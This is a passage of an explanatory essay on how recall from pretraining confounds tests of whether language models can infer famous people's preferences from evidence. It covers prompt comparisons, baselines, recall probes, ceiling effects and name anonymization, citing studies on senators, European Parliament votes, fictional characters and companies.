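# Memorization as a confound when language models predict famous people's preferences

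## What is tested when a model predicts a famous person's preferences?

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have begun to test whether these models can predict a particular person's preferences, and many of the tests use famous people. In a typical item, the prompt contains four questions, each with the answer that a US senator preferred. The model then has to pick which of two answers to a fifth question the senator would prefer. Correct picks over many such items do not by themselves show that the model learned the senator's outlook from the four examples.

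Because the senator is famous, the model's pretraining data may well include the senator's speeches, votes and interviews. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. The model may therefore get the fifth answer right without using the four examples.

Researchers want to measure whether a model can infer a person's preferences from evidence, meaning information about the person in the prompt, such as example choices, statements or a profile. The model would have to do this for a stranger. For a famous person, it could instead rely on recall, meaning it answers from something about the person that it absorbed in pretraining. Recall is a confound because it could produce the same result as inference from evidence.

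Recall is broader than memorization as computer scientists usually define it. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), for instance, measures memorization as the likelihood that a model correctly continues a training passage when given the beginning. A model could score poorly on that measure for every speech the senator gave and still have learned the gist. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists who use these models, makes a similar point about predicting which bills pass the US Congress: a model can benefit from having seen a text without memorizing it. Instructing the model to ignore everything after a certain date did not fix the problem there, so researchers can't simply rely on such an instruction.

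### Why researchers choose famous people

The fifth question is a preference pair, which consists of a question, two answers and a label marking the answer the person would prefer. Researchers collect such pairs for work on personalized alignment, which tries to make a model's responses suit one user instead of the average user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this goal with a function r(x, y, u), which measures how well response y to input x satisfies user u. The ideal model gives each user u the responses with the highest expected r. Testing a method requires knowing r for at least a few users, which is expensive to find out.

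One option is to ask ordinary people. For the PRISM dataset, participants from many countries judged answers written by models. But each participant supplied only a handful of pairs, and Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) point out in *PERSONA* that nobody can show a new model's answers to the same participants. They instead invented 1,586 people from US census data and used GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, to fill in the personal details. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) also built artificial users, by combining the scores of ten reward models, which are programs that rate responses. Invented users are always available, but there is no real person against whom anyone could check a label.

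Famous people seem to solve both problems. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) used 50 of them, including the senators Bernie Sanders and Rand Paul. Their views are on record, so readers can check whether a label is plausible. The labels are also cheap. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers on each person's behalf, and the researchers put the cost of the whole dataset at about $500 in OpenAI fees. As a check, they had nine friends judge a sample of the pairs for five of the people, and the friends agreed with GPT-4 78% of the time. That is respectable for judges guessing somebody else's taste, though the sample was small.

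A label of this kind applies to a persona, the representation of a person in a dataset or prompt, and not to the real person. Tang and colleagues draw this distinction and do not claim that their personas are faithful. They also wanted people famous enough to appear in GPT-4's training data, since otherwise it could not have labelled the pairs. This requirement creates the confound, because GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text about these people and a model under test has probably been trained on much of the same text.

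### Five routes to a right answer

Suppose the senator is a Republican with libertarian leanings. The four answers he preferred favour a lower income tax, shorter prison terms for drug offences, an end to farm subsidies and no licensing of hairdressers. The fifth question is whether the police should need a warrant to collect phone records, and the answer labelled as his preference is that they should. A model could predict that answer in at least five ways.

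The model could recall the senator's opinion itself. The senator gave a speech against collecting phone records without a warrant, newspapers reported it, and the reports entered the pretraining text. A researcher could delete the four examples, or replace them with four from a different senator, and the model would still be able to give the answer.

The model could also recall other facts about him and reason from those. Perhaps he never spoke about phone records, or spoke only after the model's training cutoff, when its developers stopped collecting training text. The model may still have learned that he calls himself a libertarian and votes against budgets for the intelligence agencies, and could easily infer from this that he would want a warrant to be required. This is also inference, and it can be good, but it relies on facts from pretraining that the model wouldn't have about a stranger.

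In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of two senators at a time and had it pick the one more likely to support gun control. The resulting scale predicted how individual senators voted on a 2022 gun bill. The model can't have recalled those votes, because they took place after its training data ended, but it could draw on the party labels in the prompt and whatever else it had learned about the senators.

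A model can apply a group stereotype without recalling any facts about the senator. The label "Republican" beside his name, or four libertarian-sounding answers, suggests a group, and the model gives that group's typical answer. Wu and colleagues' results help show how this differs from recalling facts about a person. Sanders ranked as the most liberal senator on their general scale, but in the middle of the Democrats on gun control. A model relying only on "very liberal" would have put him at the liberal end again. On abortion, the self-described pro-choice Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski ranked among the Democrats, even though the prompts gave their party.

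Stereotypes predict individual preferences only roughly. When Zollo and colleagues had a reward model choose among eight responses for each of 500 short persona descriptions, it chose the same response for more than half of the personas on close to 90% of prompts. A majority of their artificial users agreed on a response for only about half of the prompts. Real people presumably vary more than a persona description suggests. Castricato and colleagues cite work in which people's individual values can matter more for their preferences than the groups they belong to.

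The model could also choose the answer that most people prefer. If most of the public wants a warrant, a model that always picks the popular answer gets this item right for this senator and for most others. *CUPID* (2025), a benchmark in which models must infer a user's preferences from earlier conversations, lists a related error where the model assumes a common-sense preference for the request and ignores what the earlier conversations showed.

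The more lopsided the answers are, the better a model can predict them without knowing anything about the person. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models predict 27,770 individual votes on 47 proposals. About 77% of the real votes were in favour. When given no politician to imitate, two of the four models voted for all but four of the proposals, which is a fairly good prediction of how a typical member voted.

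Finally, the model could infer the senator's preference from the four answers, which is what the test is meant to measure. The answers all suggest that the senator wants the state to do less to people, and requiring a warrant fits that pattern. The boundary between this kind of inference and stereotyping is blurry. A model that infers from the four answers that the senator is a libertarian, and then predicts the usual libertarian view, has used the evidence and could do the same for a stranger. But it can't predict in this way where this senator disagrees with other libertarians. If one of the four examples had been surprising, such as a preference for keeping farm subsidies, a researcher could check whether it changed the model's predictions about related questions.

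In every one of these cases the model picks the same answer, and the score goes up by the same amount.

### The four prompts

Researchers can close some of the routes by changing what the prompt contains. The basic design has four prompts. The blank prompt contains only the question and the two answers. The name-only prompt adds the senator's name, the evidence-only prompt adds the four examples, and the last prompt adds both. The model's accuracy under each is written as A(blank), A(name), A(evidence) and A(name, evidence).

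| Route | Blank | Name only | Evidence only | Name with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the opinion | closed | open | open only after re-identification | open |
| Recalling other facts | closed | open | open only after re-identification | open |
| Group stereotype | closed | open | open | open |
| Majority answer | open | open | open | open |
| Inference from evidence | closed | closed | open | open |

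Re-identification means working out who a person is from a description that omits their name. A model that identifies the senator from his four answers can use recall even though the prompt never names him.

A study that reports only A(name, evidence) leaves all five routes open. The comparisons between prompts are what carry the information:

- A(blank) against chance, which is 50% for preference pairs, measures how much the questions give away by themselves. Popular answers count here, and so do accidents of the dataset, such as preferred answers that tend to be longer.
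- A(name) − A(blank) measures what the name is worth. It lumps together recall of the opinion, recall of other facts and any stereotype that the name suggests.
- A(evidence) − A(blank) measures what the evidence is worth when there is no name. This comes closest to the question about strangers, provided the model does not re-identify the person.
- A(name, evidence) − A(name) measures what the evidence adds once the model has the name.
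- A(name, evidence) − A(evidence) measures what the name adds once the model has the evidence. For a stranger, that bonus would mostly disappear.

If recall already settles most of the questions, the evidence can add little, so A(name, evidence) − A(name) will be small even for a model that is very good at inferring preferences. One way to check for this is to subtract A(evidence) − A(blank) from that difference. A negative result means that the evidence helps less when the name is given, as one would expect if the name and the evidence lead to many of the same right answers. None of these comparisons separates recalling the person's opinion from recalling other facts about them, because the name makes both possible.

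Kreutner and colleagues ran something close to three of the four prompts. Their measure is weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong predictions and missed ones for each kind of vote. Always predicting the majority vote scores 0.666. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.681 with only the politician's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the name and a fuller set of attributes such as age, birthplace and European group. So the name was worth very little for this model, and most of the gain came with the party. But every prompt that gave the party also gave the name. Without an evidence-only prompt, nobody can say whether the model would have done just as well for an unknown member of the same party. I'd guess

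ing that it would is reasonable, since party is such a strong predictor of these votes, but it remains a guess.

*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tests the complementary case, people whom a model has little chance of recognizing. Nine models predicted how 1,000 participants from five published user studies had answered questions about sharing data with AI systems. With no information about the participant, the models beat chance. Their written reasoning usually assumed an average user, and their predictions were most accurate for participants with moderate privacy concerns and moderate experience of AI. Adding each participant's stated attitudes and experience raised average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, to 38.6%. Since accuracy was already about 35% without that information, anyone who saw only the final figure would badly overestimate how much the models had learned about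 the individuals.

Prior knowledge and guessing are easier to rule out when models score near zero without the relevant information. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether assistants remember what a user has mentioned in passing, with questions such as whether the user has seasonal allergies. Four models first answered all 1,000 questions without seeing the conversations, and each scored below 3%. Prior knowledge and lucky guesses could therefore explain almost none of a system's later success. Preference pairs can't have such a low baseline, because random guessing gets half of them right.

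### Strangers and public figures

The distinction matters because most people who use an assistant are not famous. *PairPref* (2026) describes assistants that help choose meals and gifts and accumulate a user's preferences along the way. These assistants often have little information about the user. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user reveals a peanut allergy only in an email that the assistant is asked to polish, and the assistant later recommends a dish with crushed peanuts. Xie and colleagues note that a single user often has too few interactions for a system to learn much from them.

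For such a user, the model has no speeches to recall and no voting record to reason from. It has only the evidence, plus stereotypes and popular answers. A high score on senators is therefore a poor predictor of how well the assistant will serve this user if most of the score came from what the model associates with the senators' names. Such a score can also lead developers to pick the wrong method. On famous people, a method that is good at prompting a model to use what it absorbed about a named person could easily outscore one that is good at summarizing a few past choices, yet be useless for everyone else.

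Recall is useful to someone who only wants accurate predictions about public figures. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) reviews several studies in which political scientists asked models directly about the positions of politicians. Wu and colleagues used a model because it had been trained on so much text. Most sessions of Congress have no votes on gun control, so voting records can't show where senators stand on that issue, but there is plenty of writing about their positions.

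Wu and colleagues had a narrower worry about memory, that the model might be repeating an existing rating. Their general scale correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the standard measure of ideology from voting records, but differed from it in sensible places. For example, it put the Democrat Joe Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins, while DW-NOMINATE shows no overlap between the parties. Wu and colleagues took these differences as a sign that the model was drawing on many sources about each senator. The method depended on that knowledge, so hiding the senators' names would have defeated its purpose.

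## How much can a model predict from the name alone?

Prompting a model with only a name is the most direct way to measure what it learned before the test. If it picks a senator's answer correctly from his name, it can't have inferred the answer from evidence in the prompt, because the prompt has none.

The score means little without a baseline. If a model gets 80% of the senator's questions right from his name and 75% right from the blank prompt, the name added only five points. Researchers also need the score for always giving the majority answer, because a model without a name may give no answer or follow its own biases, and a low blank score then makes the name look more informative than it is. For politicians, researchers can also use the party as a baseline. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), which covers 225 members of the Swiss National Council, compares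 language models with a rule that gives every member the average ideology score of their party. A model that can't beat such a rule may have learned about the parties but nothing about the individual politicians.

### Little-known politicians

Kreutner and colleagues had a model vote in the role of individual members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. Each proposal had its own press release and debate, and 710 members voted on them. Titles such as "Driving licences" explain very little and official summaries mostly praise the proposal, so the researchers used speeches in the prompts instead. In these speeches, a representative of each European group, an alliance of like-minded national parties, set out the group's position. The researchers shuffled the speeches and replaced the names of politicians, parties and groups with placeholders, so the model could read the arguments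 without seeing whose they were.

In the main experiment, the prompt gave the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. The best of the four models, Llama3-70B, reached a weighted F1 of 0.793 when it wrote out its reasoning before voting. Always predicting a vote in favour scores 0.666, because 77% of the real votes were in favour. This rule correctly predicts all of those votes and is right 77% of the time, so its F1 for votes in favour is 2 × 0.77 × 1 / (0.77 + 1) ≈ 0.87. Its F1 is 0 for votes against and for abstentions. Weighting these scores by how common each kind of vote is gives 0.77 × 0.87 ≈ 0.67.

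The overall gap between 0.666 and 0.793 hides large differences between the groups:

| European group | Always voting in favour | Llama3-70B with all attributes |
|---|---|---|
| S&D (centre-left) | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| EPP (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| ECR (right-wing conservative) | 0.283 | 0.592 |
| ID (far right) | 0.135 | 0.529 |

The model scored highest on the groups where the description of the member helped least. Members of Renew voted in favour so regularly that the model did no better than a rule that doesn't use their identity. For ID, the description helped a great deal, but the score was still the lowest of any group. Kreutner and colleagues also tried a rule that assigns each member the position in their group's speech. This rule uses only the member's group and which group gave which speech, and it scored up to 0.762. Knowing the groups'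 positions was therefore enough to achieve most of the improvement over 0.666.

To find out what the name contributed, the researchers removed the other attributes, but only with the small Llama3-8B, to save computing time. With the name alone, the model scored 0.681, just 0.015 above the 0.666 it would have scored by always voting in favour. Adding the European group raised the score to 0.718, almost as much as adding the national party did. With no politician to imitate, the model voted for 46 of the 47 proposals, so its score without a name was probably very close to 0.666 too.

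The model recognized some of the members. In its written reasoning after a name-only prompt, it mentioned the correct European group at least once for 150 of the 653 members who belonged to one. This count is a rough indicator of recognition. The researchers searched only for the correct group, so we don't know how often the model named a wrong one, and with dozens of votes per member, a few of the 150 may be lucky guesses. The model could also have used a member's group without writing it down. Even for the 150, adding the full set of attributes to the prompt improved the model's predictions. The model may have learned too little about these members in training, or it may have needed the party label in the prompt to use what it had learned. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

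For a small model and an obscure politician, the name alone was almost no help in predicting votes, so recall could hardly have inflated the score. The same can't be assumed for presidents, whom newspapers write about every day. Even for US senators, according to *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, O'Hagan and Schein found in 2024 that GPT's placements on an ideology scale correlated highly with scores from roll-call votes. The result also can't be assumed to hold for larger models, since Kreutner and colleagues did not run the name-only prompt on Llama3-70B. The votes they had the models predict also took place after the models' stated training cutoffs, where these are known, which removes the most direct form of recall.

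Another of their experiments tested whether the side a speech took affected the predictions, though it could be mistaken for a test of recall. About two thirds of the speeches supported the proposal, which might have pushed the models towards voting in favour. So the researchers had Llama3-70B write a counterfactual version of each speech that argued the opposite. Answering without written reasoning, Llama3-70B scored 0.753 with these speeches and 0.772 with the originals. On average, then, the predictions did not depend much on which side the speeches took. Predictions for members on the far left and far right changed more than those for the centre.

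The counterfactual speeches changed the description of the proposal but not the description of the person. A model could do well in this experiment by using either the party given in the prompt or memorized information about the politician. To tell which it used, a researcher has to change the prompt's description of the person.

### Famous, ordinary and invented names

Research on much better-known people began with older models. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024), 600 people rated the personalities of public figures, and the researchers kept the 226 figures whom enough raters recognized. They took GPT-3's embedding of each name, a list of 12,288 numbers representing the name inside the model. A regression trained on the other figures predicted each figure's average ratings from these numbers. The predictions correlated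 with the ratings at 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the trait, after a correction for noise in the ratings.

Later that year the same researchers dropped the regression. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024), they gave ChatGPT-4 a name and a short personality questionnaire and asked how most people would see that person. Its answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.76 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 to 0.77 for ChatGPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between them is a good reason not to reuse one model generation's name-only score for the next.

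These studies concern personality as the public perceives it, so a model could describe a film director's public image well and still be wrong about which of two essays she would prefer. Some of the accuracy came from stereotypes. When Cao and Kosinski controlled for gender, birth year and how much people liked the figure, the correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.70. They did not control for profession, and the people the model rated highest on openness were mostly artists.

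In both studies, predictions were only slightly better for more popular figures, with correlations of about 0.15 between accuracy and Wikipedia page views. But everyone in the sample was very famous, because the researchers started from the 300 most-viewed figures and then dropped the ones few raters recognized. Fame could therefore matter more across a wider range of people.

A much wider audit, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), tested eight models on 100 public figures and 100 invented names, and asked about 50 attributes such as date of birth, religion and occupation. The models had to complete sentences that broke off two letters into the last word, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". The researchers varied the wording and tried 20 random letter pairs as well as the first two letters of the true answer. Where possible, they also compared each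 model's probabilities with those for the same sentence about "this person", which serves much the same purpose as subtracting A(blank) from A(name).

Most models' answers converged on a single value far more strongly for the public figures than for the invented names. The larger models also predicted better, with an average F1 of 0.48 against 0.22 for the three small ones. One of the small models was Llama 3.1 8B, which Kreutner and colleagues used for their name-only prompt under the label Llama3-8B. It was also one of the two models whose confidence differed least between famous and invented people. The weak result for European politicians may therefore be due as much to the model as to the politicians.

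The attributes that matter most for predicting opinions were among the easier ones for the models to infer. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports that the larger models often identified public figures' religion, party membership and sexual orientation with a precision above 0.8. A model can work out many of a senator's opinions from these attributes. But the audit concentrated on facts that are easy to verify, so it does not establish how often a model can recall a person's position on a particular question.

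Models could be highly confident without having any information about a person. For invented people, most models gave default answers, often with high confidence, such as that the person was ambidextrous or had a phone number starting with +1. Only Ministral 8B had almost no confidence in its answers about these people. Staufer and Morehouse suspect that its developers built in a safeguard against made-up answers.

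Accuracy for ordinary people fell in between. The researchers asked 303 EU residents to look up some of their own attributes, and GPT-4o was right 45% of the time on average. It got sex or gender right in 94.4% of cases and native language in 77.8%, both of which a name often suggests. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for the rest.

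Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes, which guessing the most common answer would not explain. But the letter pairs may have helped it. The probes for a blue-eyed participant included "bl", the start of the true answer. The random pairs always contained a vowel, so they could not include "br" for brown. The comparison with "this person" should remove some of this advantage, but perhaps not all.

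A name carries information about sex, ethnicity and nationality even when the person is absent from the model's training data, and A(name) − A(blank) includes the effect of that information. To isolate recall, an invented name that suggests the same sex and origin is a better baseline than a blank. For a senator, the prompt should add the same title and party to both names. The model can then use the same stereotypes with either prompt, but only the real name allows it to recall a particular person. Researchers would need to check that the invented name doesn't belong to a real politician.

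### Checking recall one question at a time

An average over many questions does not show which answers the model recalled, but finance researchers have a way to estimate this case by case. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) addresses studies in which a model reads a headline about a company and predicts whether the share price will rise the next day. If the headline is older than the training cutoff, the model may have absorbed what the price did next. The researchers therefore wrote a recall query without the headline. They gave the model the company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the shares closed up or down on the day before. They told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall.

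They then read the probability the model assigns to each of the three words before it produces one. The sum P(up) + P(down) measures how strongly the model commits to an answer, and P(up) − P(down) gives the direction. Kodak is their clearest example. In July 2020 the company announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose as much as 318%. Given only the company and that date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

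A model might simply be overconfident, but the pattern over time suggests otherwise. The average of P(up) + P(down) was well above zero for the years in the training data and fell almost to zero right after the cutoff in December 2023. The measure also helped to explain when the headline forecasts worked. Gao and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

return = a + b · forecast + c · recall + d · (forecast × recall)

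Here "recall" is P(up) + P(down). A positive d means the forecasts are more accurate where recall is higher, which suggests that memory is contaminating them. Within the training period, a rise of one standard deviation in recall made the forecast's effect about 32% stronger. For 2024, after the cutoff, d was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Researchers could adapt the query to opinions by keeping the person's name and the preference pair but removing the evidence. For the senator, the question could be whether he thinks the police should need a warrant to collect phone records. The model would answer A for yes, B for no, or "unknown" if it does not recall his position. R = P(A) + P(B) is then the probability that the model picks either position. If P(A) is 0.85 and P(B) is 0.05, R is 0.90.

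A high R is harder to interpret here than in finance. A company and a date give little reason to expect a rise rather than a fall, but a question about warrants already suggests a popular answer. The researcher should repeat the query with an invented senator of the same party. If R drops to 0.15, the model's commitment depends on the real name. If R stays near 0.90, the model is probably guessing from the question and the party. Swapping A and B is also sensible, in case the model favours one letter.

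The researcher can then compare these values with the main test results. Suppose the model, given both name and evidence, answers 95% of the high-R questions correctly and 60% of the low-R ones. Much of its overall score then comes from questions it might have answered without the evidence. The low-R questions may also be harder for other reasons, so the researcher should check accuracy on the evidence-only prompt too. If the same gap appears there, difficulty or re-identification could explain it.

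Asking for details makes the query more demanding. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasting questions, uses a prompt that asks whether the model recognizes the event and, if so, for details such as the date, venue or final score. For the senator, these could be the date and occasion of his speech about phone records. A correct date would be much stronger evidence of memorization than a correct choice between A and B. Staufer and colleagues make a similar point about full dates of birth, which a model would guess correctly less than once in 35,000 attempts. Failing to give a date proves little, because a model can learn a politician's position without retaining the source.

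Models may also refuse to answer, as some treat a real person's political or religious views as private, particularly when the prompt gives no reason for asking. Counting refusals as errors can make evidence look useful when it isn't. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 name-only questions correctly, get 10 wrong and refuse the other 30. Adding four example choices to the prompt then stops the refusals, and the model gets 25 of those 30 questions right from memory. The difference A(name, evidence) − A(name) is now 25 points, although the model has inferred nothing from the examples.

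Reporting refusals separately would expose this problem, and reading the model's probabilities can reveal a preference that its answer doesn't express. But probabilities weren't available for GPT-5 and Grok-3 in the name audit, so Staufer and Morehouse had to count the models' answers instead. Researchers without access to probabilities can repeat the same query many times and count how often the model chooses A, B or "unknown".

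### When the name leaves no room for the evidence

A high name-only score leaves little room for evidence to improve it, which is called a ceiling effect. If a model answers 92 of 100 questions about a senator correctly from his name alone, four examples of his choices can correct at most eight answers. Suppose they correct three. For an obscure state legislator, four examples might raise the same model's score from 60 to 80. The gains are 3 and 20 points, but the model may be equally good at inferring preferences from examples in both cases.

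One partial remedy is to divide the gain by the room that was left:

g = (A(name, evidence) − A(name)) / (1 − A(name))

This gives 0.03 / 0.08, or about 0.38, for the senator and 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.50, for the legislator. The two results are now much closer, but the senator's figure depends on only eight questions, and one more correct answer would raise it to 0.50. Those eight are also unrepresentative, since they are the questions that the model could neither recall nor guess correctly, perhaps because the senator's view is unusual or the label is wrong. In a dataset such as WikiPersonas, where human judges did not always agree with GPT-4's labels, even a perfect model of the real person might not get close to 100%.

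Even without recall, a score can be near its ceiling if one answer is usually right. In the European Parliament, always predicting a vote in favour already scored 0.901 for members of Renew, so even excellent evidence about one of them could have added little. Methods that put the person's name before every question, as Tang and colleagues did in some of their tests on WikiPersonas, also leave evidence little room to help when the model has already learned a lot about that person. A small gain from evidence is informative mainly on questions where the name-only score is close to the blank score and both are well below 100%. Evidence had room to help on those questions, so a small gain suggests that the model made little use of it.

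## Does hiding the name make the model rely on the evidence?

When a model already knows most of a person's answers, researchers can use the evidence-only prompt, which leaves out the name. But the evidence may still reveal who the person is. Researchers can remove more detail to prevent this, though they risk removing information a model would need to predict anyone's answer.

### Degrees of anonymization

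Anonymization means removing or changing the parts of a text that show whom it is about. Suppose the evidence includes a sentence from a news report about the senator, whom we can call Hale:

| What the researchers change | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Senator Hale told growers in Dunmore, where he once worked as a dentist, that he and Senator Ortiz would vote to end farm subsidies. |
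| His name | Senator A told growers in Dunmore, where he once worked as a dentist, that he and Senator Ortiz would vote to end farm subsidies. |
| Related names and places too | Senator A told growers in Town B, where he once worked as a dentist, that he and Senator C would vote to end farm subsidies. |
| The wording | A politician with a background in health care told farmers that he would vote to end their subsidies. |
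| Everything except the preference | This person prefers to end farm subsidies. |

Replacing only the name does very little to hide who he is, since few senators can have been dentists in Dunmore. The last version gives almost no clues to his identity, but it also loses some evidence. A politician who says this to an audience of farmers probably holds the view firmly, and a model could use that to predict how he would answer related questions.

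Example choices are already close to the last version, so they are easier to anonymize than a written profile. But the questions can still contain clues, such as a description of a bill the senator sponsored.

Researchers can also hide different details separately. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for models that trade shares, has four versions of each task: one with the real company and date, one without the company, one without the date and one without either. Comparing them helps to separate what a model remembers about a company from what it remembers about a period. For the senator, a researcher could hide his name, his party or both to estimate how much of the score comes from each.

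### Fictional characters without their names

Researchers have tested name-hiding most directly in role-playing, where a model answers as a character from a novel or television series. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, suspected that models do well at this because they remember famous characters. They replaced the name of the character being played with a placeholder throughout the prompt, but kept the character's profile and the preceding dialogue. They put the name back before scoring the responses.

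Their main benchmark has 77 characters and about 8,000 questions in Chinese. A reward model rates each response from 1 to 5 on a dozen qualities. Five of these, which cover the character's knowledge, behaviour and way of speaking, make up a score for character consistency:

| Model | With the name | Without the name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
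| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

Peng and Chen's results suggest that the name probably helps the models a little. This is weaker than their conclusion that anonymization significantly reduces performance and that earlier results may have benefited from memorization. Only GPT-4o's performance fell by a statistically significant amount, about 2% of the range of possible ratings. Across all qualities and all three models, 31 of 36 ratings fell, but only five of those falls were significant, all of them GPT-4o's.

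It is also unclear whether hiding the name stopped GPT-4o from recalling what it had memorized. If it had been using the name to recall facts about the character, its knowledge ratings should have fallen most, but none of the three fell significantly. The largest fall, from 2.839 to 2.607, was in the rating for how well its behaviour fitted the character.

Another of Peng and Chen's experiments suggests a different explanation, that GPT-4o may write flatter dialogue when the character it plays has no name. They had the model fill in a personality questionnaire in character and then added the resulting four-letter personality type to the prompt. On a subset of characters, with names still hidden, this raised GPT-4o's consistency score from 2.801 to 2.975. The gain was nearly twice the drop from hiding the name, even though the personality type came from the model itself and added no new facts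 about the character.

On a second benchmark, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses and more often preferred those written with the name. However, this judge had access to the character's identity and was instructed to favour responses richer in the character's knowledge and memories. It could therefore have rewarded details that the model had memorized from the books and that were not in the profile.

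The placeholder also hid very little. If Harry Potter's profile lists Ron and Hermione as his friends, the anonymized version still lists them, so any model that has learned the content of the books could work out who the character is. Peng and Chen acknowledge that models may infer identities from such clues, but they did not test how often this happened. Llama's score may therefore have barely changed because it relied on the profile all along, or because it recognized the characters without their names.

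In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) tested recognition by asking three models to name the sources of 200 passages, each about 300 words long, from 40 novels, films and television series. They then replaced the characters' names in three ways. For example, Sheldon and Amy became P0 and P1, Andrew and Sally, or Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
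|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Placeholders | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| New names from the same culture | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| New names from another culture | 40% | 24% | 32% |

Renaming made recognition much less common, but GPT-4o could still name the source of two in five passages even with the most effective method. For Llama, ordinary English names reduced recognition far less than placeholders did.

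Jiang and Ferraro then replaced the characters' names with names from another culture and measured how accuracy changed on six tasks. Accuracy fell most when the models had to identify the speakers in a dialogue without speaker labels, where GPT-4o dropped from 78.2% to 32.0%. This task depends heavily on knowing how a character such as Sheldon talks, and that knowledge is hard to use once he is called Jie Zhang. Adding short descriptions of the characters hardly helped.

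Inferring a character's personality from a passage is closer to predicting a preference. On this task, GPT-4o fell only from 56% to 52% and DeepSeek V3 from 44% to 40%, although Llama fell from 62% to 46%. A large fall on one task therefore doesn't reliably show how much recall contributes to another.

To check whether renaming had made the questions harder for everyone, Jiang and Ferraro gave both versions to three graduate students. The students' accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Two of them had never seen the series, so they couldn't have relied on memories of it, and a drop in their accuracy would have suggested that the renamed version was missing evidence. Three readers are very few, but the check is sensible and other researchers could easily copy it.

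### When the description gives the person away

Re-identification is also common well outside fiction. An early example is *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), in which a model was given some of a reviewer's past reviews from the film website IMDb and a plot summary of another film, and had to predict how the reviewer would rate it. The concern was that GPT-4 remembered the films, including how highly people had rated them, not that it remembered the reviewers, who were ordinary users.

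The researchers first replaced the names of characters and places in the plots. They kept family relationships visible, so Glenn and Iris Holland became William and Emily Thompson. Then they summarized the plots to remove details. GPT-4 could name 84.5% of the films from the original plots, 57.5% after renaming and 27.0% after summarizing.

Finance researchers have found similar rates for companies. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), models read news with the company's name removed and picked the company from four candidates. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time and one openly available model 32%, compared with 28% for a guess that ignored the text. The researchers matched the wrong candidates to the right one by how much news coverage they had received. With random candidates, always picking the company with the most coverage would have been right 36% of the time.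 A similar test for senators should offer four who are about equally famous, preferably from the same party.

More thorough anonymization can greatly reduce the identification rate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, studied transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors. When software replaced names, places, numbers and dates with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.9% of the companies. The researchers also had a model mask each transcript, check whether the company was identifiable and, if it was, paraphrase the text, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini could then name only 9.0%. This figure is low partly because the procedure keeps changing a text until a model fails to identify the company. A stronger model might still identify some of them.

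These rates aren't directly comparable, because picking from four candidates is easier than producing a name. In each case, though, replacing names left many of the texts identifiable to at least some models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked models for historical economic and financial figures and found that masking did not prevent recall.

A model that can search the web can also identify people who aren't famous from their text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that such a model re-identified, with high precision, both pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News and participants in interviews run by the AI company Anthropic. Because the model used search as well as memory, this result does not show what a model could do from pretraining alone. Researchers who test models on anonymized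 people should switch off web access, or the model may look up the answers.

None of these studies measured how often models recognize politicians from their preferences. There is reason to expect a high rate if the prompt says the person is a sitting US senator, because there are only about a hundred of them, compared with thousands of listed companies. If the senator wants shorter prison terms and no farm subsidies, that might narrow the candidates to a handful of Republicans.

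### When hiding the name removes evidence

Anonymization can also lower accuracy when the model has no answer to recall. Wu, Yang and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Once software masks the name and the number, a model reads the same sentence about both companies.

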